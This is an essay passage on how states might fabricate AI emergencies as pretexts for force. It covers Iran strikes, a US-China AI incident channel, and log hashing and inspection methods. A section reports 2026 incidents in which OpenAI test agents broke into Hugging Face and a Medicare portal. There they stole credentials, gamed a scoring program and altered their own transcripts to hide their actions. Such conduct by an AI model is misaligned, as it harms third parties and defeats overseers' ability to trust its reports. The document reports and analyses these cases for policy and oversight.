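Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, challenged the objection in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2006. He drew on political scientists' research into how disputes turn into wars and argued that leaders become partly bound by the reasons they give. If a leader wants a province but talks only about the persecuted minority there, he strengthens the officials and citizens who care about that minority. He can also more easily accept a deal that protects the minority and leaves the border alone. A leader who talks about territory or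 national honour has trouble accepting less. Goodman concluded that encouraging aggressive states to justify themselves in humanitarian terms might prevent some wars.

Russia's war with Georgia two years later counted against this theory. On the night of 7 August 2008, after days of clashes, Georgian forces shelled the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia sent in its army. Its leaders accused Georgia of genocide, and Russian officials said about 2,000 people had died. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, invoked the responsibility to protect, a doctrine that governments had endorsed at the UN in 2005. Russian investigators later confirmed 162 civilian deaths in South Ossetia.

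An EU fact-finding mission led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini reported in September 2009. It blamed Georgia for starting the open war and accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers. But it found no basis for Russia's charge of genocide and concluded that Russia's advance deep into Georgia went far beyond reasonable defence. Russia had justified the war on humanitarian grounds, but its troops had occupied Georgian towns well outside South Ossetia, and within three weeks of the shelling it had recognised the region as an independent state. In 2022 Putin also accused Ukraine of genocide.

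Goodman's defenders could point out that Russia gave these reasons when its tanks were already moving, whereas his argument concerns the months in which a dispute builds up. They could also note that Russia stopped short of the Georgian capital, though foreign mediation and military caution explain this at least as well. International law contained no right of humanitarian intervention in 2008, yet Russia's leaders still invented the massacre, so leaving the exception out of the law does not prevent pretexts.

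Goodman's argument has some force when applied to AI. If the accuser in the invented case complained for months about a rogue training run, the small country could shut its data centre and invite the world's press, and the accuser would have to stop or find another reason. The public statement in Article XII would work similarly, because citizens and allies could hold the attacker to the stopping conditions it had announced. But Iraq admitted inspectors in 2002 and was invaded anyway. An AI emergency would also probably develop faster than the slow build-up Goodman had in mind.

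The more serious danger is the members' promise not to retaliate. Governments have always been able to make false claims without a clause like Article XII, but other countries have been free to condemn them, impose sanctions or refuse to help. Under the draft, members would give up part of that freedom in advance, even though the attacker would judge the evidence for itself.

### Iran, the precedent the draft cites

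Scher and colleagues list the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 among the precedents for protective actions. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to forestall Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's programme had outside inspectors, but the two attacking governments still made their own judgement, which suggests that governments might do the same under a rule allowing force against dangerous AI projects.

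Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations told the Security Council, in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), that the United States had acted in collective self-defence to remove the threat to Israel from Iran's nuclear programme. Vice President JD Vance called the strikes "very narrowly tailored", according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*.

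There were good reasons to worry about Iran. It had enriched uranium to 60 per cent purity, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent that weapons makers prefer, and no other country without nuclear weapons had done so. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors.

But there was little evidence that Iran was building a bomb. Truthout's *IAEA Head* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Trump's director of national intelligence, had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that he did not care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having a bomb. After the strikes, he claimed that they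 had "obliterated" the sites.

Iran then barred the IAEA from its enrichment sites, which inspectors had visited regularly until the war. By the following spring nobody outside Iran could say where all the highly enriched uranium was. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998, another precedent that Scher and colleagues cite, and did not return for almost four years. In both cases the attackers knew less about the suspected weapons afterwards than inspectors on the ground could have told them, which made the next accusation harder to check.

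The next accusation against Iran led to a much bigger war. On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva and agreed to keep talking, the United States and Israel attacked again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reprints a later American legal statement that lists the campaign's goals as destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories, navy and other security infrastructure, and ensuring that it never had nuclear weapons. Trump also urged Iranians to take over their government. On 2 March Grossi told the IAEA's board he had no indication that the attacks had hit any nuclear facility, though Iran's envoy said one had been hit, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran's nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026).

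Grossi's view of the threat had changed little. News On AIR's *No Evidence Iran Is Building a Nuclear Bomb* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, but was seriously concerned about its stockpile and could not give an assurance that its programme was peaceful until Iran cooperated. Supporters and opponents of the war could each quote part of his assessment.

The American government made its legal case in a letter of 10 March to the Security Council, as Article 51 requires. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes its claim that the attacks were "necessary and proportionate" self-defence, including the defence of Israel. In the letter, Waltz (2026), the American ambassador to the UN, describes the strikes of June 2025 as "crippling" and accuses Iran of negotiating in bad faith since then. If those strikes crippled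 Iran's nuclear programme, it is harder to see why a new war was needed eight months later, but Iran might have been rebuilding and still had uranium that nobody could account for.

In a statement of 21 April, Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, added the broader argument that the campaign was only the latest round of an ongoing armed conflict with Iran. If that is right, the United States did not have to show that a new attack was imminent.

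The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) defends the strikes as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. In its letter to the Council, summarised by Meletis (2026), Israel also presented Iran's policies as a threat to its existence. For a small country facing a hostile government that might soon have nuclear weapons, waiting for final proof could mean acting too late. Supporters of a rule allowing attacks on AI projects reason in the same way.

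Most lawyers who criticised the war start from the text of Article 51. Just Security objected that the United States had not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it or on Israel, and called talk of a continuing conflict a red herring. A Carnegie Endowment legal analysis places the burden of justification entirely on the state that uses force. Davit Khachatryan, in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, argues that the attack broke off negotiations in bad faith and that overthrowing a government would be unlawful even if the nuclear danger were real. He thinks the attackers' reasoning has no natural limit, since it lets any powerful state decide alone that a neighbour might become dangerous.

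According to L'Orient Today, Iran's ambassador told the Security Council that claims of a preventive attack or an imminent threat had no legal basis. He then invoked Article 51 to justify Iran's own strikes on American bases in the region. Bahrain, one of the countries those strikes hit, called them aggression. Every government that used force in this war therefore cited Article 51.

Rubinstein's argument would be especially useful to a state making false claims about AI. A state that had once sabotaged a rival's data centre, and suffered some retaliation, could call every later attack part of the same conflict. It would need evidence only for the first attack, and it might never have presented any if that attack was covert.

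The June 2025 strikes on Iran might have passed as the kind of protective action that Article XII of the draft treaty describes, because they had a few named targets and ended quickly. The 2026 campaign would have broken the treaty's ban on regime change, since Trump openly wanted a new government. But the UN Charter already protected Iran's political independence and did not prevent the attack. Britain, France and Germany responded with a joint statement that called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes.

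After three months of war fought partly over Iran's nuclear programme, the IAEA reported to its members no major changes in its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. The agency was still asking Iran what had happened to the enriched uranium. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in late June 2026 that inspections would take place. By then, inspectors had been shut out of the enrichment sites for a year.

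## 2026: how long it took to find out what AI systems had done

The IAEA's inspectors had years of their own records on Iran before it shut them out. No worldwide body inspects AI companies, so after an AI incident outsiders learn mostly what the company and the victim choose to tell them. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long it takes to find out what happened. Most of them involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps on a computer with little supervision. In the slowest case, a government took twelve weeks to learn that an agent had broken into one of its websites.

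OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, ran the agents in three of the four cases below. The fourth concerns an American intelligence report that a chatbot got wrong. The dates for the attack on the company Hugging Face come mainly from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which follows papers that the Australian government released in November.

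| Date in 2026 | Case | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Hugging Face | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board |
| 18 June | Medicare | An OpenAI agent breaks into a statistics portal in Australia, where it is already 19 June |
| 27 June | Hugging Face | A monitoring tool warns OpenAI of suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' attack on the company reaches its peak |
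| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI finds evidence that the agents were its own, and says so publicly the next day |
| 12 August | Medicare | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in |
| 26 August | Hugging Face | OpenAI publishes its report, and two outside research groups publish theirs |
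| 7 September | German wiki | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has sent it an incident report |
| 10 September | Medicare | OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs the portal |
| September | Chinese cargo ship | CNN reports that an AI error nearly led American forces to board the ship in the spring |
| Late September | Medicare | Australia's prime minister announces the break-in |
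| 23 November | Medicare | The Australian government releases its emails and text messages |

### Who noticed

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Its engineers used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days, but they could not tell whose system it was. They thought somebody might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its restrictions, or might be using a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses implied a hostile person behind the attack. In fact, the attack came from agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing, using models without the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI says it never intended the agents to attack anyone.

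OpenAI also did not realise at first that the attack came from its own test. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the intruders had accessed its data. An internal tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the attack to their test the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems on the day of the alert, so the company may have found the link partly because the agents were still active. OpenAI conceded in its report that it could have responded sooner to the earlier signals.

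In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, found out only when OpenAI told it. OpenAI had found the break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the break-in might still be unknown.

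### Who held the records

Hugging Face could see what the intruders had done on its machines. Only OpenAI had records of where the agents were running, what its researchers had asked them to do and what the agents had written while they worked. These records mattered most for establishing the motive. News reports at first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the hacking test. METR and Redwood Research, two American groups that study the risks of advanced AI, read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents spent most of their effort getting the automatic scoring program to accept those answers as honest work, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. The public therefore had the wrong explanation for five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

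Even the agents' written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why they acted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which AI systems concealed their reasoning from the tools researchers use to examine it.

People worked quickly once they knew where to look. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents about a day after the alert of 19 July. The Medicare case took so long mainly because of delays that had little to do with how hard it was to investigate. The break-in went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then waited another four before telling Australia. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and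 that it attracted hoaxes. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Medicare case does not seem to be among them. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a slower track than the others.

Asking the right company did not always help either. After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

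### Who confirmed the account

METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI arranged interviews with its staff and handed over about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. From these, the researchers established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is strong evidence about the attack. But OpenAI had asked the researchers to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the missed warnings in May and June depends on the company's own report, which is believable on this point because it embarrasses OpenAI.

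METR has since asked for more than it received in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Such an inquiry would probably take longer than five weeks.

The Australian government did its own checking, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, a signals intelligence agency. Its first public account was more reassuring than the papers it released later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, saying that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information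 Age's timeline, based on the November papers, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles may have meant only that the agent obtained nothing private there, but his listeners could not have known from his description that it had tried.

After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, the European Commission acknowledged receiving the company's report but would not say when it had arrived. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had met the legal deadline for reporting.

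### A bigger emergency or a hostile country

These incidents were unusually easy to investigate. The agents did limited damage, OpenAI could shut down its tests, and the victims still had their own records. OpenAI admitted what had happened, and it operates in a country where officials can demand documents. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it before the reports of 26 August appeared. But nobody was trying to prevent a war, and the people who took days to answer an email might have answered a threatening government within an hour. Twelve weeks is therefore a poor estimate of how long a check would take in a crisis.

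A much larger emergency would leave traces on more machines. But if networks and power had failed, investigators might have no working systems to examine, and the company's engineers would be trying to stop the AI.

If the AI belonged to a company in a hostile country, outsiders might never learn more than Hugging Face had by 16 July, when it knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who owned them. Any government could then accuse whomever it chose. An accused company's denial would not settle the matter, even if it was sincere. Had a foreign government correctly accused OpenAI on 18 July, OpenAI would have denied it in good faith, because it still thought it might be one of the victims. A government that remembered this case would have a reason to ignore the next company's denial, even a correct one.

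The known cases are only those that somebody discovered and published, so they exclude anything a company failed to notice or a government kept secret. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

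### An AI acting alone or on orders

A government caught hacking a neighbour could falsely blame a runaway AI, in the same words OpenAI used when it told Australia that "our models took actions we did not intend". Australians had good grounds to believe OpenAI, since the company had reported itself and a health statistics portal is an unlikely target for spies. A government looking for a pretext could also describe ordinary hacking by a rival as the work of an AI that nobody could stop. In both cases, investigators would have to find out whether a person was directing the system.

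Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in an unfamiliar situation
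- drifting gradually away from its intended behaviour

The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed at least two of these signs, since they took credentials without permission and worked to conceal what they had done. That would place the incident near level 4 on the paper's warning scale, except that these agents were in a test and not in public use.

The indicators are less useful for deciding who is behind an attack, because an agent working for a spy agency would also steal credentials, mislead people and resist removal. Victims rarely know what a system's operators wanted, so they can rarely tell whether its actions were "unauthorised" or "unintended".

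Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, in which, for example, many automated systems interact too fast for people to supervise. For accidental cases, he recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market. For adversarial cases, he recommends measures that grow more severe in stages, starting with closer monitoring. But if victims mistook a system directed by a government for an adversarial AI and began to escalate, they would be escalating against that government.

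In 2025 Elika Somani and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed a framework for emergency preparedness which, in Gruetzemacher's summary, emphasises organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Such planning might have prevented OpenAI's warning from ending up in a public inbox. Another RAND analysis that year, by Vermeer, examined ways to stop an AI that had spread around the world, including shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude. A government considering these measures would need to be very sure that it had identified the problem correctly.

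Four kinds of evidence would help.

| Evidence | If the AI acted alone | If a state or criminal group used it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People asked for something else | A person chose the target or the aim | The operator |
| What the attack was for | Something of little use to people, such as how a test is scored | Money, secrets or military advantage | The victim has part of it |
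| Computers and payment | Machines the developer normally uses, or ones the AI took over | Machines rented or stolen for the purpose, perhaps under a false name | Cloud companies and the owners of the machines |
| Response to discovery | The operator tries to stop the system and warns victims | The attack continues in another form, and nobody admits to it | Everyone, after a while |

The instructions would be the best evidence, but they are also the easiest for the operator to withhold. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, although METR and Redwood may have seen them in the transcripts. Investigators who see only one side of an attack can mistake its purpose. Hugging Face saw an intruder collecting passwords and internal data, as a thief would, and could not tell from its own logs that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program.

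The German wiki case shows how much outsiders can learn from computer evidence. Roughly half the accounts involved had names that suggested a connection to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The Next Web points out that anyone can name an account after an AI laboratory and that Microsoft has many other cloud customers. It gives more weight to the accounts' behaviour, because they shared tactics and made backup pages when moderators deleted their work. That behaviour suggests AI agents working together, but it doesn't show who set them to work. A government that wanted to frame a company could rent the same cloud service and choose similar names.

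An operator's response to discovery is hardest to fake for long, because a state that means to continue an attack eventually has to do so. But a company may also keep quiet because it is frightened. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its silence towards Australia in late August would have thought it was hiding something worse than it was.

### Forged logs and generated pictures

In an AI emergency, the accuser's main evidence would probably be a log, which is usually a text file that anyone with access can rewrite. Hugging Face's engineers had to separate real damage from decoy activity in their logs. METR and Redwood found that the agents had also run a large project to alter the records of their own actions, including their earlier transcripts. So investigators can face false evidence even when no person has tried to deceive them.

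If an accused company produced logs showing that its system had behaved normally, its accuser could claim that the system had edited them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This does not mean that they changed anything the tool recorded, but a hostile government would ask how OpenAI could be sure they hadn't.

Logs are more convincing when separate organisations hold them. To forge the whole record of the July attack, someone would have had to make matching changes to Hugging Face's 17,000 events and OpenAI's transcripts, and the cloud companies would have their own traffic records. An accuser who has invented an incident is likely to have only one set of logs, so it would be useful to ask first which other organisation can confirm them.

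Someone faking pictures of an AI system's escape would do better to show its supposed results than the data centre itself, perhaps a hospital without power, or an engineer confessing that the system has got out. In 2022 investigators exposed separatist films from the Donbas partly by finding an old recording that the makers had reused. A picture that AI has generated from scratch has no older original to find. Journalists can still check it with people on the spot, for example by telephoning the hospital, but that takes longer than sharing the picture.

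Chatbots are not a reliable way to find out whether a picture is genuine. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting the claims it was checking to the main chatbots shortly before it published its own findings. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Most of the chatbots it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of an airliner's cabin window as real, and others wrongly said that footage came from Iran or Israel. Some corrected themselves days later, often by citing Full Fact's articles. These corrections therefore depended on people having already checked the claims, and a delay of days was long during the war with Iran.

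Some false alarms involve no forgery. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* traces a popular story about the American eavesdropping agency to an *Economist* article. The article quoted Senator Mark Warner, who said the head of the military's Cyber Command had told him that Anthropic's latest model could break into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. On social media, this secondhand remark became a report that an AI had hacked the NSA.

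### The Chinese cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was wrong, and a chatbot had produced the error. CNN reported the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources.

Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at the American special operations command in Hawaii used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which commanders treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more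 closely, realised where the finding had come from and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war".

On this account it was an honest error, because the analyst apparently believed the chatbot and the commanders believed the analyst. It resembles the mistake over the NSA translation of 4 August 1964, which left out the times that would have shown it described an earlier fight. The standard format of the 2026 report likewise concealed how the analyst had reached the conclusion. In 2026, however, somebody checked the basis for the report before anyone used force. They could do so quickly because the analyst, the underlying intelligence and the operation all belonged to the same armed forces. Boarding the ship would also have revealed the truth about its cargo, but according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a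 Chinese Ship*, it would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident with China.

A similar mistake could begin an AI emergency. An analyst might ask a chatbot whether a rival's data centre is using more electricity than its declared work requires, and the chatbot might wrongly answer that a secret training run is under way. A minister who announced this would believe it, and only someone who rechecked the electricity figures would find the mistake.

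The evidence for the ship incident is thin. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to its questions. The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* adds that Central Command, responsible for American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets.

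## Late 2026: safeguards tested against an invented AI emergency

American officers called off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship after checking their own analyst's work, without needing to call Beijing. If the doubtful evidence had concerned a Chinese AI system, they would have needed information from China to check it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a communication line for AI incidents. This is the closest they have come to a safeguard against a false alarm, but they have published very little about how it will work.

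### The US–China incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They gave the task to the officials who negotiate trade, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, whose teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the teams had held a first session on AI and agreed on a channel for incidents, according to a summary of its statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

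The presidents endorsed this at their Washington summit later that week. The official American text, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. China's foreign ministry promised the same channel but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying it respects the American wording.

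As Stan points out, the fact sheet does not define an incident. The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Without a definition, the channel could be used for anything from a company's thirteen-hour outage to a threat to human survival, and an accuser could present an outage as such a threat. The Chinese statement also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which might matter more if one of them were preparing a strike.

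In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Going by EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he appears to have meant that each government would warn the other about its own models. In an invented emergency, one government would instead claim that the other's system was out of control. It could use the line to make that claim, but neither government has publicly promised to answer such a message. EconoTimes also found no public statement on who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

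Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never launch a major military action on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement would do little against a pretext, since people invent pretexts. It would not have prevented the cargo ship mistake either, because the analyst and the commanders who believed the chatbot were all human.

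The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* noted that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day. The governments then set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News (2026) reported.

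The talks have firm political limits. In a Brookings interview (2026), a guest named Edelman said that they take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In September Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, Beijing says it would prefer the United Nations as the main channel, but it is also willing to talk to Washington.

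A line that only carries messages could also help a liar. Suppose one government sends an alert at night claiming that an AI system in the other country has escaped, and demands a shutdown within six hours. If nobody answers, the accuser can publicly call the silence an admission. A duty officer who denies the claim may not know anything about the system, just as OpenAI's staff did not in the days after the attack on Hugging Face. The line would be much more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand on what an alert must contain and how long the other side has to reply.

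### What companies must tell their governments

A government can pass on only what it knows, and what companies must report varies by jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, suggests reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers fifteen days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

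Under California's definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The break-in by OpenAI's agent at an Australian statistics portal would probably not qualify. China's rules set deadlines as short as one hour, but they cover cybersecurity incidents on Chinese networks, whatever the cause.

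In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' hacking skills, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Nine American agencies and offices help oversee advanced AI, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of reducing risks with China. Responsibility is also divided in China.

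The gap could make the American government look guilty when it was not. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to tell the Chinese authorities within hours, but the company might not have to tell anyone in Washington. Beijing would then call on the new line, knowing more about the agent than the American government did, and an honest American reply that it knew of no such incident would sound like a lie.

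Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials have asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common rule on reporting incidents after release would help the channel more directly, and neither country would have to reveal how its models work.

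### A duty to notify and answer

The channel lets a government send a warning but does not require it to. Governments accepted a duty to give such warnings about nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, which the Soviet Union announced only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The convention they adopted that September requires a state to tell the countries an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, when and where it happened and what it released.

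For AI, a duty to answer accusations would matter as much. The accuser would have to name the system, the machines it had reached and the time. The accused would have to acknowledge the message within hours and reply within days. The draft treaty of 2025 has similar deadlines, though it lets members attack without waiting for them. Requiring details makes it harder to lie, because other governments can check a named data centre and date, and the accuser cannot easily switch to a different site later.

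The message also has to reach somebody who can use it. Before launching a rocket to study the northern lights in January 1995, Norway notified about thirty countries, including Russia. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before they realised the rocket was harmless. A channel for AI incidents would need staff and technical advisers available at all hours, and regular test calls. Even a working line does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

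### Preserved logs

An accuser could claim that an accused company had rewritten its logs. Hashes, which programmers have used for decades, make that charge harder to sustain. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single letter of the file changes the hash. A company could send the hash of each hour's logs to an outside body without revealing their contents. Months later, inspectors could read the logs, recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones the company sent, to confirm that nobody had altered the files since.

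Web browsers already depend on a public version of this. The organisations that certify websites add each certificate to records that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit, so that people can detect forged certificates.

The method does not prove that the logs were true when the company wrote them. If an AI system had already corrupted its own monitoring, the hash would match a false record. A company might also fail to record something. Rules would therefore need to state what to log (connections to outside networks, the instructions people gave, the number of copies running) and how long to keep it. Separate records at the cloud company and the internet provider would also help.

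### Inspectors and technical verification

In 2025 several researchers studied how governments could check an agreement on AI. The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and three colleagues. They looked at projects using thousands of advanced chips and described six largely independent ways of checking them:

- security features built into the chips
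- devices that record data passing between the chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

Inspectors would learn most from the devices on the network cables. They could keep hashes of the data passing through, pick a few moments at random and ask the company to repeat the calculation in a sealed room that both sides trust. If the result matched, the chips had been doing what the company claimed. Yonadav Shavit proposed a related method in 2023, in which a developer saves occasional snapshots of a model during training and inspectors rerun short stretches between them. Neither scheme would require the company to hand its model to a foreign government.

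Baker and colleagues warn that much of this equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a determined cheat, and that governments could abuse it if there are no safeguards. It also mainly shows whether a company has trained or used a forbidden model. To test whether people can still stop a system, inspectors might watch the operators shut it down, compare the number of running copies with the number the company had authorised, and look for unexplained connections. They could still miss a dormant copy elsewhere.

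Inspectors would also need rules on who can send them and who can stop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful model. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" in another member's territory. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused may cover equipment unrelated to the complaint. If the Council finds the request abusive, it considers whether the accuser should pay for the inspection.

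This is fairer than the procedure for biological weapons, which lets the accused veto a finding and has no penalty for false accusations. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the chemical treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that it would face one in return.

The United States and China seem unlikely to accept anything similar soon. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice rather than become an arms control negotiation. They want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts, and cite a 2024 Geneva meeting that stalled. Such exchanges could still make later inspections easier. If Chinese and American experts had already agreed on how to test whether a system obeys a shutdown order, they could run the test much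 sooner in a crisis.

### Evidence before force

A rule could require a state that claims an emergency abroad to publish its evidence before attacking, or to explain to outsiders why it cannot. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration published spy-plane photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba while it was still deciding whether to bomb them. The photographs helped persuade allies but also showed Moscow how good the cameras were. Kennedy had already imposed a naval blockade, so the rule would have to allow defensive steps short of an attack.

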